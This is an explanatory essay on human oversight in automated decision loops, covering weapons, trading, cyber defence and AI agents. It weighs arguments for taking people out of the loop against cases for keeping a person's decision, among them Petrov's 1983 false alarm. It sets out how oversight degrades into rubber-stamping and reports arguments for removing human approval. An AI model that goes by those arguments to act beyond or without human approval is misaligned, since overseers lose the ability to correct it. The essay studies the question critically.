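# Human deliberation and oversight in fully automated decision loops

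## What an automated decision loop is and where a person can stand in it

An automated decision loop is a repeating cycle in which a machine observes something, decides what to do, acts, and then observes the result. A simple example is a thermostat, which reads the temperature, switches the boiler on or off, and reads the temperature again. Programs that trade shares, guns that shoot down mortar rounds and software agents that shop for their owners follow the same pattern with much more at stake. None of them has to wait for a person between steps, so their tempo, the number of decisions they make in a given time, can far exceed a person's.

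People disagree about whether a person should have to approve each action. Requiring approval slows the loop down, but the person sometimes catches a mistake. The dispute is hard to follow partly because writers use the same few terms, especially "in the loop", for quite different arrangements.

### One turn of the loop

The best-known description of such a cycle comes from John Boyd, an American fighter pilot who became a military theorist. It has four steps: observe, orient, decide and act (OODA). One example of such a cycle is adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car a set distance from the one in front.

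- **Observe.** A sensor measures the gap and the speed of the car ahead.
- **Orient.** Software works out what the readings mean, given the car's own speed and the distance the driver chose. Say the gap is closing too fast.
- **Decide.** The software selects a response, here braking and not just easing off the throttle.
- **Act.** The car brakes.

Then the sensor measures the gap again, and the new reading shows whether the braking was enough. This repeated measurement makes the sequence a loop, and the next pass can correct an error or compound it.

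Boyd meant something less tidy by "OODA loop". Chet Richards, who turned Boyd's pencil draft into a computer graphic in 1995, recounts in Slightly East of New's *Deconstructing The Essence of Winning and Losing* (2025) that Boyd used the term for years without defining it. In 319 earlier slides, the term appears by itself on only five pages; Boyd nearly always wrote of operating "inside" an opponent's loop. He defined it in his last presentation, finished by January 1996. Richards reads the definition as an account of how people build and revise a stock of practised responses for moments that leave no time to think.

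The simpler reading is common in military writing. Thom Hawkins, a US Army project officer for AI, writes for the Modern War Institute that one can see war as an effort to shorten one's own cycle while slowing the enemy's. On this reading, a pause is only a disadvantage. On Richards's reading, much of the useful thinking happens in preparation, long before action.

AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out several steps on their own, also fit this pattern. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) describes their loop as data, model, agent, action and then new data. It also distinguishes prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. Predicting rain, for example, is a separate step from recommending an umbrella, which is separate from buying one. A person can step in between any two of these stages.

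### In, on and out of the loop

The US Army lawyer DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, traces the phrase "human in the loop" to a 1965 report for NASA, which divided control systems into those that contained a person and those that did not. The phrase has since taken on several meanings, and Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, identify three lineages: in aviation the person prevents harm, in autonomous weapons the person authorises an action, and in machine learning the person's responses help to train the model.

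A person is usually said to be in the loop when they must approve each action before it happens, on the loop when the system acts by itself while they watch and can stop it, and out of the loop when the system acts with nobody approving or watching at the time. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) gives a good test for telling the first two arrangements apart, which is to ask what happens if the person does nothing. If the system then produces no decision, the person is in the loop. If it goes ahead anyway, the person is on the loop.

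Here is how that works out in three imaginary cases, with a fourth row for someone who only fixes limits in advance.

| Where the person stands | Online purchase | Share trade | Missile interceptor |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | The agent fills a basket and waits for the buyer to press "pay" | The program proposes an order and a trader confirms it | The battery tracks a missile and holds fire until an officer gives the order |
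| On the loop | The agent places the order and the buyer has an hour to cancel | The program trades while a trader watches and can halt it | The battery fires unless the operator calls it off |
| Out of the loop | The buyer learns of the order when the parcel arrives | The program trades overnight with nobody at the screen | The battery fires with nobody at the console |
| Sets limits only | The buyer fixes a top price and a list of shops, then leaves the agent to it | The firm caps the position and the day's loss, then lets the program run | The commander fixes the sector, the hours and the kinds of target, then leaves the battery switched on |

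The cases differ most in how much time a person has to act. An hour is enough to cancel a coat order. The trader on the loop can halt the program but probably cannot stop any particular order, because it may go through before anyone has read it. The interceptor's operator has even less time. In the US Army's C-RAM system, an operator certifies the target before a gun shoots down incoming rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. DiNapoli writes that the time before the gun fires is typically short, and a former operator described the job as close to the limits of human reaction. Some writers count a person in that position as already out of the loop.

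A person can also control a system by setting its limits in advance, which Baum and Laux call "anticipatory" control. They illustrate it with a self-driving car that asks the driver to confirm each lane change (in the loop), selects its own route unless the driver overrides it (on the loop), and makes emergency stops too fast for anyone to intervene. But the driver may be able to adjust the sensitivity of the emergency braking beforehand, and so judge the range of things the car may do rather than each act. For this to be more than design, Baum and Laux say, the person must be able to review how the system behaved and revise the limits. They class such a person as on the loop. By the usual definitions, though, the person is out of the loop, because nobody is approving or watching when the brakes come on.

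A person's role in a decision loop depends on policy as well as on the machine's capabilities. A Congressional Research Service primer (2026) notes that US military rules classify weapons mainly by the operator's role in selecting targets. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, some weapons can operate fully autonomously and are semi-autonomous in the field only because of doctrine and policy. A new order could therefore change the operator's role without any change to the weapon.

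### Ten levels of automation

Sheridan and Verplank (1978) drew up a finer scale in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, while studying remotely controlled undersea vehicles. Most later writers use the version in Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000). At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 2 it offers a full set of options, at level 3 a short list, and at level 4 a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time. At level 7 it acts and then informs the person. At level 8 it informs the person only on request, and at level 9 only if its program determines that it should. At level 10 it does everything and ignores the person.

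Baum and Laux argue that the step from level 5 to level 6 is unlike the others, though the steps look even on paper. At level 5 the system needs the operator's approval to act, while at level 6 it acts unless the operator stops it. An operator's absence therefore holds everything up at level 5 but lets everything through at level 6.

A gate that requires a person's signature is not necessarily the better safeguard, because the person may sign without reading the page. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month study that adopts Baum and Laux's scheme, places oversight in the strict sense "on the loop", meaning that the overseer stands outside the process and can correct it, whereas an approver is part of it. One person may do both jobs.

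### Delay, hesitation, deliberation and the authority to stop

"Slowing the machine down" can mean four distinct things. Delay is time that passes before an action. Hesitation is a delay in which the action can still change or lapse. Deliberation is the weighing of reasons for and against an action. Authority to stop is the power to prevent an action or break it off. Hesitation includes delay by definition, but otherwise each can easily occur without the others.

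Delay, hesitation, deliberation and control are distinct. A bank transfer that takes two days to arrive and cannot be recalled is only delayed. If the sender can cancel it during those two days, the delay becomes hesitation, but there is no deliberation if the sender never thinks about the transfer again. Hesitation does not require a person, since a trading program can hold an order for half a second and drop it if the price moves. Deliberation does not require a pause at the moment of action. A commander can spend a week working out what an interceptor battery may fire at, and the battery then fires at once. Deliberation also does not by itself give a person control, since an outside analyst might weigh the same reasons just as carefully and have no power over the battery.

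Problems arise when a person has some of these and everyone assumes they have the rest. A reviewer in a benefits office might have a whole day for each file and full power to overrule the computer, but see only a name and a score, which leaves almost nothing to deliberate about. DiNapoli cites a starker case from the campaign group Article 36, in which a person presses "fire" every time a light comes on. A supervisor with a clear screen, a working stop button and half a second to act has real authority but no time to use it. Hawkins describes a cashier whose till priced a paperback at over a thousand dollars. When the customer protested, the cashier shrugged and pointed at the monitor. The cashier had enough time and information to question the price but, as Hawkins sees it, the job was only to report it.

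*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) lists four things an overseer needs to reduce risk: causal power over the system or its effects, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and fitting intentions. A stop button that does not work gives the overseer only a "pseudo-option". Self-control includes being able to keep one's attention on the task, and watching a fleet of driverless vehicles could be so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. Time is not one of the four conditions, but an overseer who has no time can make little use of knowledge or power.

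Even a well-placed overseer can fail. Mitchell and colleagues point to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it, and to approval fatigue, the decline in attention from approving many requests in a row.

### Is there a loop at all?

Some critics would stop describing these systems as loops. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, accept that a remotely operated robot has a real loop, in which sensors send readings to a controller, the controller sends commands back to the motors, and a person can be part of the circuit. They deny that most deployed decision systems have anything similar. Software that scores loan applications, for example, takes in data from many places and produces a decision, but nothing routinely returns to where the data came from, so a person who checks the score is not in a loop.

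Wilson and colleagues also note that "in the loop" has two meanings. Someone who says "keep me in the loop" wants information without expecting to act on it, while a person in a control loop gives commands. A company can therefore use the phrase to suggest that people have control when they only receive information. They call this "humanwashing", after greenwashing. They accept that a loop exists where people's corrections feed back into a model's learning, but its purpose is training rather than oversight.

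DiNapoli objects that anyone can draw the loop to suit themselves. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but on the loop if the process is keeping the distance from the car ahead. The loop picture also focuses attention on the person at the controls. After the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker in 2017 and ten sailors died, Navy investigators blamed the crew, but federal investigators found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. DiNapoli would instead judge targeting systems by "meaningful human control", which roughly means that a system should respond to human reasons and that its actions should be traceable to a person who understood them.

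Official usage tends to support DiNapoli. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets after activation without further intervention by an operator. Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* also calls this "human out of the loop", although the definition, read literally, covers a weapon whose operator is watching and could stop it. Yet in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defense official says that a human operator has always been in the loop under the same directive. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 uses "in the loop" for systems in which a human initiates the action. A human could initiate an attack without approving each shot.

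Wilson and colleagues seem right about one-off decisions on loans, benefits or job applications. Their objection applies less to a trading program, an interceptor or a shopping agent, which can all take in the results of their latest actions. Baum and Laux's test works in both cases, because one can ask what happens if the person does nothing even when there is no loop.

### Three questions in one

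Whether it is desirable to remove human hesitation depends on three questions: whether removing it leads to better decisions, whether the wider system stays stable when many fast loops act on one another, and whether people stay in charge of what matters to them. The answers can differ for the same machine. A trading program might price shares better than any trader and still, alongside a hundred similar programs, help cause sharp price swings. A shopping agent might find a better coat than its owner would have, but the owner might have wanted to choose it.

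## The case for taking people out of the loop

Some soldiers, engineers and security specialists think that a person who must approve each action often does more harm than good. Their main argument is about speed, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. The faster side wins some contests.
2. A loop that waits for a person cannot run faster than that person.
3. People who have to keep up with a machine stop judging its recommendations and start approving them.
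4. A person who only approves costs time and adds no judgement.
5. So in those contests, people should leave the loop.

Premises 1 and 2 show only that approval has drawbacks. Someone could accept both and still think that the benefit of catching mistakes outweighs those drawbacks. The argument therefore depends mostly on premise 3, because if it is true, reviewers catch very little. A second, older argument is that people often make worse decisions than machines even when they have plenty of time.

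### Hyperwar

John Allen, a retired US Marine Corps general, and Amir Husain, the head of an AI company, made the military case in a 2017 article, *On Hyperwar*. *When machines will do the planning, executing, and adapting*, an extract from their book on the subject, defines hyperwar as conflict with almost no human decision-making in the OODA loop, so that each turn of the loop takes almost no time. People would give broad instructions, and machines would plan, fight and make thousands of smaller decisions along the way.

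Husain and Allen's reasons include capacity and coordination. A person can make only so many decisions before needing a rest, but software can be copied onto more hardware. Coordination matters because a small force can beat a larger one if it gathers quickly at one point, strikes before the enemy can reinforce, and disperses. That takes many linked decisions about where to strike, what to hit and how to avoid return fire. Husain and Allen expect machines to make all these decisions simultaneously for a large group of sensors and weapons.

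Their position is less absolute than the definition suggests. In a 2017 C4ISRNET interview, *Emerging hyperwar signals AI-fueled, machine-waged future of conflict*, Husain said that the choice to start a war rests with people, and that a person might have to approve the use of weapons for some time, especially in peacetime and smaller conflicts. Husain thought that a force with too much human control would lose to a faster enemy, but that reducing human control too far too soon would put transparency and safety at risk.

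### Hill and Gerras's conveyor belt

*Lucy in the Chocolate Factory* (Hill and Gerras, 2024) gives the fullest argument for premise 3. It is the second article in a three-part series in War Room, the online journal of the US Army War College, where Andrew Hill and Stephen Gerras teach strategic management and behavioural science. The title refers to an episode of the sitcom *I Love Lucy* in which Lucy and a friend wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt. When the belt speeds up, they hide the chocolates they have missed in their mouths, clothes and hats. The supervisor sees no unwrapped chocolates and calls for more speed.

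Hill and Gerras argue against "humans with AI", the official American approach, in which machines advise and people make the final choice about using force. Its defenders reason that people and machines each have abilities the other lacks, so the two together have more abilities than either alone and will therefore perform better. Hill and Gerras doubt that human judgement is so special, but they mainly object to the assumption that more abilities will produce better performance. They argue that how well people decide also depends on their working conditions, which would be terrible in a fast war.

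More sensors, more autonomous weapons and more complicated networks produce more decisions and leave less time for each. The people deciding also can no longer set the pace. If one person takes slightly too long, the autonomous units fall out of sync with one another and the next recommendation is slightly out of date, so delays compound.

Then a bottleneck forms, because recommendations arrive faster than people can review them. Overloaded people decide badly, late or not at all, and Hill and Gerras think a late decision may be worse than a bad one. Overloaded officers may not get help, because at the worst moments everyone else needs it too, and military culture discourages giving up. So they improvise, and Hill and Gerras describe three ways they do it.

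- They bundle decisions. An officer approves one large plan without examining the smaller recommendations inside it. On paper the officer is still in the loop, but for everything inside the bundle the officer is at best on the loop.
- They defer to the machine. Hill and Gerras quote a user of Lavender, an AI system that Israel reportedly used to select bombing targets in Gaza, who spent 20 seconds on each target and felt like "a stamp of approval".
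- They alter the settings without permission. An officer might mark decisions as less urgent, allow more time for a response, ask for summaries in place of full data, or let the machine handle more kinds of decision by itself.

Each shortcut clears the queue but creates risks later. Extra time at one desk can upset the timing of units elsewhere, and a summary can leave out an important fact. Hill and Gerras use the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of "normal accidents", which holds that complex systems with tightly linked parts are prone to small errors growing into large ones. Shortcuts are small errors of this kind, and they become routine because they solve the immediate problem.

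In the third article, Hill and Gerras quote Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the US Air Force, as saying, "If the human is in the loop, you will lose." Kendall would let people supervise the AI but thought they would lose if they tried to intervene, so the purpose of such supervision is unclear.

The mechanism is plausible, but Hill and Gerras offer little evidence of how often it operates. They rely on a scene from a sitcom, the recollections of two Lavender users and Perrow's theory of accidents, but have no measurements of how reviewers perform as a queue grows. Perrow's theory also counts against their remedy, because removing the people leaves a system just as complex and tightly linked, and an error might spread further before anyone notices it.

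### Defending a computer network

In cyber defence, once a flaw in a program becomes public, attackers can write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to break in, while defenders hurry to install a fix. A May 2026 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a national-security news site, argues for a faster defence. AI tools can now find a flaw and write the fix, but they usually send the fix to a person for review. If an attacker needs only minutes to exploit the flaw, that review may give the attacker time to break in first. Attackers have already automated much of their work. An article for the Modern War Institute describes an operation that went from reconnaissance to stealing credentials faster than any human team could, with people stepping in at only a few points.

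The Cipher Brief's contributor relies on the Zero Day Clock, a tracker maintained by security researchers. According to the tracker, the average time between a flaw's disclosure and its first observed exploit fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a week and then a day in 2026. The average is projected to reach an hour by the end of 2026 and a minute by 2028.

Those projections deserve some suspicion because Zero Day Clock fits an exponential curve to past data, and the curve will continue to fall whether or not attackers can keep up with it. In a blog post also titled *Zero Day Clock*, Jericho (2026) complains that key terms lack clear definitions and that almost nobody was tracking exploited flaws in 2018, when the data begin.

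Other counts show the same trend. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, Google's threat researchers found that in 2018 attackers began using a flaw an average of 63 days after its fix came out. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, the annual report of Google's incident-response business Mandiant, puts the latest average at about seven days before the fix. Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* reports that the security firm VulnCheck counted 884 newly exploited flaws in 2025. Attackers had used nearly 30% of them on or before the day the flaw received its public catalogue entry, up from 24% a year earlier, although some of those flaws had already appeared in public advisories.

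The negative average complicates the argument about review. If attackers strike a week before a fix exists, approving the fix faster won't prevent the attack. Defenders would gain more by finding the flaw first, and machines have become very good at that. The Cipher Brief's contributor cites Anthropic's early 2026 report that its Claude model had found over 500 serious flaws in widely used open-source software, many of which had survived decades of expert review.

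Automatic action makes more sense once an intruder is inside. Criminals who break into a network often pass their access to a second group, such as a ransomware gang. Kutscher reports that the median time before this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, and no person can reliably understand an alert and respond to it in 22 seconds. But intruders in Mandiant's 2025 investigations had spent a median of 14 days in the network before anyone detected them, so the defenders in those cases lost most of their time before they knew there was an intruder to respond to.

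### Are people worse judges anyway?

The argument from quality has a long history in psychology. In the first article of their War Room series, *Meat Versus Machines*, Hill and Gerras draw on Paul Meehl, an American psychologist who compared the predictions of clinicians and other professionals with those of statistical methods. The methods were often crude, yet they consistently matched or beat the experts. Hill and Gerras add that experts often reach a different conclusion when given the same data a second time.

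*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) is a meta-analysis of many studies that compared two ways of predicting human health and behaviour. In clinical prediction a person weighs the facts in their head, and in mechanical prediction a formula or table is used instead. On average the mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate. They did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and had no large advantage in the rest.

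These studies long predate today's AI, and they mostly tested simple arithmetic on a few facts. People are generally good at collecting information and worse at combining it, which suggests that a person may be more useful gathering and checking facts early in a loop than making the decision.

Machines can now do much more than combine facts that people have gathered. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) gives results on GPQA, a set of doctoral-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Experts with PhDs answer about 65% correctly. The best GPT-4 result was 39% when researchers released the test in late 2023, and by 2026 the leading model scored about 94%. *The oversight paradox* also describes how, as a machine takes over more of the work, its reviewers lose first-hand knowledge of it and become less able to spot errors, which supports premise 3.

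But many decisions, unlike exam questions, have no known answer. Even if a formula could estimate very accurately how likely a prisoner is to reoffend, someone would still have to decide how much risk justifies another year in prison. Consistency also has a drawback. A faulty program makes the same mistake everywhere, while different doctors' errors partly cancel out over many patients.

Hill and Gerras accept that some experts deserve trust. They cite research by the psychologist Gary Klein on firefighters, who size up a fire by matching it to ones they remember. They also cite the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's three conditions for reliable expertise: a predictable environment, repeated practice, and quick, clear feedback. War seldom provides any of these, so Hill and Gerras doubt that officers can develop good intuition for it. They think software has better prospects because it can survive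 its mistakes and learn from them. Yet software also needs clear feedback, and it will get little more of that from a real war than officers do. A simulated war contains only the patterns that its designers put there.

The claim that people are tired is the weakest part of this argument. Husain and Allen cite research, which they credit to Kahneman, as showing that low glucose caused judges to rule wrongly on appeals. They seem to mean a study by Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011), who found that Israeli parole boards ruled more favourably early in a session and after a meal break. In *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, Glöckner (2023) ran simulations and concluded that the study overestimates the effect. Favourable rulings take longer, so judges who avoid starting a long case just before a break would produce a similar pattern without being tired or hungry.

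Later evidence is mixed. In *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) found no sign of decision fatigue in the judgements of staff at a national medical advice line. But *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* cites findings that doctors prescribe more antibiotics as a shift goes on, and more opioids for back pain by the end of the day. Where fatigue is real, shorter shifts might fix it more cheaply than removing the doctor.

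### Could a machine be more humane?

Hill and Gerras also suggest that an AI designed to take account of risks to people could make more compassionate choices than a person using an AI that only supports decisions, partly because the AI's advice may change how the person sees others. They cite research by Shane Schweitzer and others in which people rated job applicants as more robotic, and less capable of complex thoughts and emotions, when told that an algorithm had selected them. An officer reading a computer's list of targets might react in the same way, though a study of job applicants doesn't establish this.

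Husain argues that armies write their procedures partly to protect their own soldiers. A machine has no life to lose, so its commanders could order it to take greater risks to avoid killing bystanders. For example, a swarm of small drones might fly in close, confirm that the target is the right person, and attack with very little explosive.

This is a real advantage, but much of it remains if a person stays in the loop. A drone that can safely fly closer can often wait for a person's answer. The comparison is also unfair because it sets a carefully designed machine against a hurried person, when better design could give that person more time. And a commander who cared less about bystanders could give the same drones different instructions.

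### How often is the decision the slow step?

Premise 2 matters only when waiting for a person takes up a large part of the loop. If one turn of the loop takes time *T*, and the person's decision takes *d* of that, removing the person makes the loop *T* / (*T* − *d*) times as fast.

An imaginary artillery unit needs 40 minutes to find a target, two minutes for an officer to approve the strike and one minute to fire. Removing the officer cuts the total from 43 minutes to 41, making the loop about 5% faster. For a gun defending a base against mortar rounds, the machine's steps might take one second and approval four. Removing the person makes that loop five times as fast, and probably determines whether the gun hits the rounds. Hill and Gerras would reply that the artillery example understates the effect of approval delays, because small delays add up across a network of linked units. That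 is fair, but the total delay depends on the network, and they give no figures.

Faster decisions also do little for an army that is waiting for ammunition. Husain and Allen discuss logistics and expect robots to need mainly energy and ammunition. That would help, but the supplies would still have to arrive. Political choices are slow for other reasons, since leaders may want time to hear from allies or to let an enemy back down.

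Premise 1 has been tested less than its popularity suggests. In Dakota Digital Academy's *Limits to Automated & AI-Controlled Military Systems*, a participant in four futuristic war games recalls that the value of speed was assumed when it should have been tested. The participant found the case for speed persuasive at the time. The premise still looks right for mortar defence and for stopping an intruder within seconds. The Cipher Brief's contributor similarly limits it to particular decisions in particular settings, and wants people to keep making most other decisions.

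### Fewer people or fewer decisions?

Overload does not by itself justify removing reviewers, even if Hill and Gerras are right about its effects. Suppose a system produces 60 recommendations an hour and a proper review takes five minutes. One reviewer can handle 12 an hour, so the backlog grows by 48 an hour. The organisation could remove the reviewer, hire four more, or have the system send only the 12 recommendations each hour that most need a person's judgement. If it does nothing, the reviewer will probably cut each review to one minute, which is the behaviour Hill and Gerras predict.

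Their answer is that in an intense war nobody has four spare reviewers and the enemy sets the pace. This is convincing for incoming missiles, but less so for a list of targets drawn up by an army's own software, because the army chooses how many names to put on the list and how quickly to work through it.

The Cipher Brief's contributor supports premise 4 by arguing that reviewers either redo the machine's work, which leaves little point in using the machine, or don't, which leaves little point in having reviewers. But checking work is often much easier than doing it. An engineer can test a fix in far less time than it takes to find the flaw and write the fix, and can study risky fixes closely while checking only a sample of the routine ones. The contributor concedes that reviewers still catch some errors, including obvious ones that AI is bad at recognising, though such errors are becoming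 rarer.

Some advocates of speed would move people's authority to other points in the process. Annett (2026), in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, an essay from the US National Defense University, proposes shifting people's role during a conflict. They would approve actions that commit a country to something or risk escalation, supervise where speed matters more, and shape the machine's aims and thresholds throughout. However, switching roles during a fight would itself take time and attention.

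Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) describes a similar division of labour in a calmer setting, drawing on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where scientists used AI agents. People set an agent's task and permissions beforehand, watched for serious failures while it worked, and reconstructed afterwards what it had done. The study found that each practice was necessary but not sufficient alone.

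### Who answers for the result?

Someone must still answer for mistakes when the approver is taken out of the loop. Annett holds that faster fighting does not reduce commanders' accountability at all. Husain says that anyone who fields a system that breaks the laws of war must face prosecution. Neither explains how to decide which of the many people involved should answer for a mistake. If a weapon stays within its limits and still hits a school, the commander can blame the engineers, the engineers can blame the data, and the official who approved the weapon can point to the test results. INSS's *Losing the Loop* describes this problem as growing with autonomy, with responsibility first spreading across everyone who designed and authorised the system. At the highest level of autonomy, it says, an action may be impossible to attribute to anyone.

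If an approver had 20 seconds and no realistic chance to refuse, their name on the record identifies someone to blame but gives investigators little information about who was in control. Removing such an approver could make the record more accurate, provided that someone with real power over the system's limits accepts responsibility before switching it on.

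## The case for keeping a person's decision

People who want to keep human decisions defend a person with enough time, information and power to change what happens. Few of them would defend an approver with 20 seconds and no real chance to refuse. They have three main reasons for keeping a person's decision. The person may notice that the situation differs from the one the machine's designers had in mind, someone has to answer for the result, and a pause before acting gives people a chance to change their minds.

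These reasons support different arrangements. Safety requires someone with a separate view of the facts, and responsibility requires someone who understood the system, perhaps months before it acted. Only the argument about changing one's mind requires a pause at the moment of action.

### Wiener's warning

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, disputed the common belief that people can always correct a machine because they made it (*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, 1960). Some draughts-playing programs could already beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of training. People might not work out why such a machine acted as it did until long after it had finished. Wiener compared this to a driver who sees a wall too late to brake.

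An operator with a stop button also needs timely information to know when to use it. Wiener described a similar problem in patients with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because they cannot sense where their limbs are. He also imagined a bottle factory set to maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt with a mountain of unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The owner finds out too late even though nothing in the factory happens especially fast.

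The warning fits Hill and Gerras's case against approvers just as well, so it doesn't straightforwardly favour human approval. Wiener himself advised that when an action is too fast and irrevocable to interrupt, people should be quite sure beforehand that the purpose they gave the machine is the one they want. He worried that a machine that learned to fight from war games might win on points and destroy the country if the scoring differed from what the country really wanted.

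### The night of 26 September 1983

The best-known case of a person overruling a machine is that of Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov. He was the duty officer in a bunker south of Moscow, the command centre for Soviet satellites that watched American missile fields. The Soviet military had formally accepted the satellite system only nine months before he overruled it.

Shortly after midnight a siren sounded and a red screen showed the word "launch". Petrov recalled in BBC News' *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) that the system rated the reliability of the alert as "highest". A minute later it reported a second missile, then a third, a fourth and a fifth, and the message changed from "launch" to "missile strike". Petrov couldn't move for a few seconds. No rule limited how long he could think, but he knew that every second he took left the country's leaders with less time.

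Several things made him doubt the alert:

- There were too few missiles. Petrov expected a real American attack to be massive. Sweeney (2022), in *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*, repeats what he told the Washington Post in 1999: "When people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles."
- Nobody else could see them. Radar operators told him that they had registered nothing, and the satellite's visual picture did not show a launch.
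- The alert was suspiciously clean. A target had to pass 28 or 29 checks, and Petrov was not sure that one could have passed them all in those conditions.
- The system was new, and its operators knew that it produced false alarms.

Petrov also had reasons to trust the alarm. The crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault, and under the protocol he was supposed to rely on the computer readouts. He still telephoned the duty officer at army headquarters and reported a malfunction. Twenty-three minutes later nothing had exploded, and he knew he had been right. Thirty years later, he said the odds that night had been 50-50.

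The likely cause was sunlight. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, think that high clouds over a missile base in Montana reflected the sun into the satellite's infrared sensors, which registered the glare as the hot gases of a rocket. Soviet planners had chosen a shallow viewing angle to cut out background light, but near the autumn equinox the sun, the clouds and the satellite could line up so that this angle made the glare much worse. This fits the safety argument because the designers had not foreseen the situation, and Petrov used knowledge about how wars start that was not in the program.

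### How much does one success prove?

Petrov's case proves less than the popular story suggests. In that story, he kept the alarm from his superiors, who would otherwise almost certainly have retaliated. Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, has since examined the command system in detail and concludes in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025) that a catastrophe was extremely unlikely.

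The alarm had apparently gone automatically to the General Staff, so Petrov added an assessment to it rather than holding it back. Officers higher up would probably have recognised the alarm as false anyway. In peacetime, Soviet missiles could not physically carry out a launch order until the leadership sent a "preliminary command". The leadership would then wait for confirmation of the attack, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022), which Podvig runs, counts at least three layers of command above Petrov's centre. It still praises Petrov's decision, because he could not know what anyone else would do.

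Soviet planners had built a pause into their strategy years earlier. They expected enough missiles to survive an attack for them to retaliate afterward, so nobody would have to fire on a warning alone. Podvig thinks this was perhaps the most important protection against false alarms.

The historical record also can't separate good judgement from a general habit of disbelief, because every known alarm of this kind was false and an officer who disbelieved all of them would have a perfect record. If one alarm in a thousand were real, that officer would be right 99.9% of the time but would miss the one real alarm. Experiments on reviewers can distinguish judgement from habit because they count missed errors and wrongly rejected answers as well as successes.

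Petrov believed that his colleagues, who were career soldiers trained to obey, would have reported an attack. If so, the safeguard depended on who was working that night. Podvig's survey also describes a more encouraging case from the mid-1970s, when a technical fault sent an order to go on combat alert to about thirty command centres of the Soviet missile forces. All but one recognised the order as a mistake and ignored it. Whether that result is good enough depends on how much harm a single failure could cause.

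The officers were sceptical because they had long experience of unreliable equipment. People would trust a better machine more, so they might question its rare mistakes less. Petrov could also check the computer's warning against radar reports and a visual picture, whereas the benefits reviewer who sees only a name and a score has nothing to check the score against.

### Who answers for a machine that learns?

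Responsibility is another reason, besides safety, to want a person involved. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) begins with how people ordinarily assign blame for machines. The operator learns what to expect from a manual and, by following it, takes responsibility for the result. If the machine does something the manual doesn't describe, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, someone who burns down a house with a candle is at fault, but the candle's maker is at fault if the candle explodes.

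Machines that learn in use upset this arrangement. Matthias imagines an office lift that adapts to traffic and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, causing a missed meeting that loses a company money. The manufacturer could not have predicted what the lift would learn, and nobody in the building chose its behaviour. Matthias calls this a "responsibility gap": no one has enough control over the machine's actions to be fairly held responsible for them.

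Adding a human checker does not always help. One of Matthias's examples is a program that looks for lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist. Requiring a pathologist to confirm each result would defeat the program's purpose.

A company can still pay for damage it could not have foreseen, and many legal systems require this for some products. The gap is therefore more about blame than compensation. It matters most where people want more than money, as they do after a wrongful killing.

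Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, takes up such a case. An autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. There was no malfunction, and the aircraft had its own reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. Sparrow considers three candidates for blame:

- The programmers may have warned the buyer that this could happen. If the machine learns from experience, blaming them is like blaming parents for what their grown children do.
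- The commander accepted a risk by sending the aircraft. But the more it really chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to punish the commander for those choices.
- The machine is not a suitable object of punishment unless it can suffer in a way that people would find morally serious.

Sparrow argues that a just war requires someone who can fairly be held responsible for each death, and concludes that armies should not use autonomous weapons. He compares these weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for an adult to control fully and too immature to be blamed themselves.

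Sparrow's argument covers fewer machines than his paper's title suggests. He accepts that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were like long-range artillery, where the officer who orders the shot is responsible for a stray shell. He also thinks that requiring human approval would avoid the problem for a time, though he expects battle to become too fast for it. Part of the problem remains even with human approval, because if a fighter pilot shoots at an icon that a computer has wrongly marked as hostile, it is unclear how much of the decision was the pilot's.

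Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest closing the responsibility gap by having a person of high standing accept "blank check" responsibility for the machines in advance. Consent makes it less unfair to punish that person, but it doesn't give them any more control over the aircraft, so on its own it does little for the soldiers who are trying to surrender.

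### Tracking and tracing

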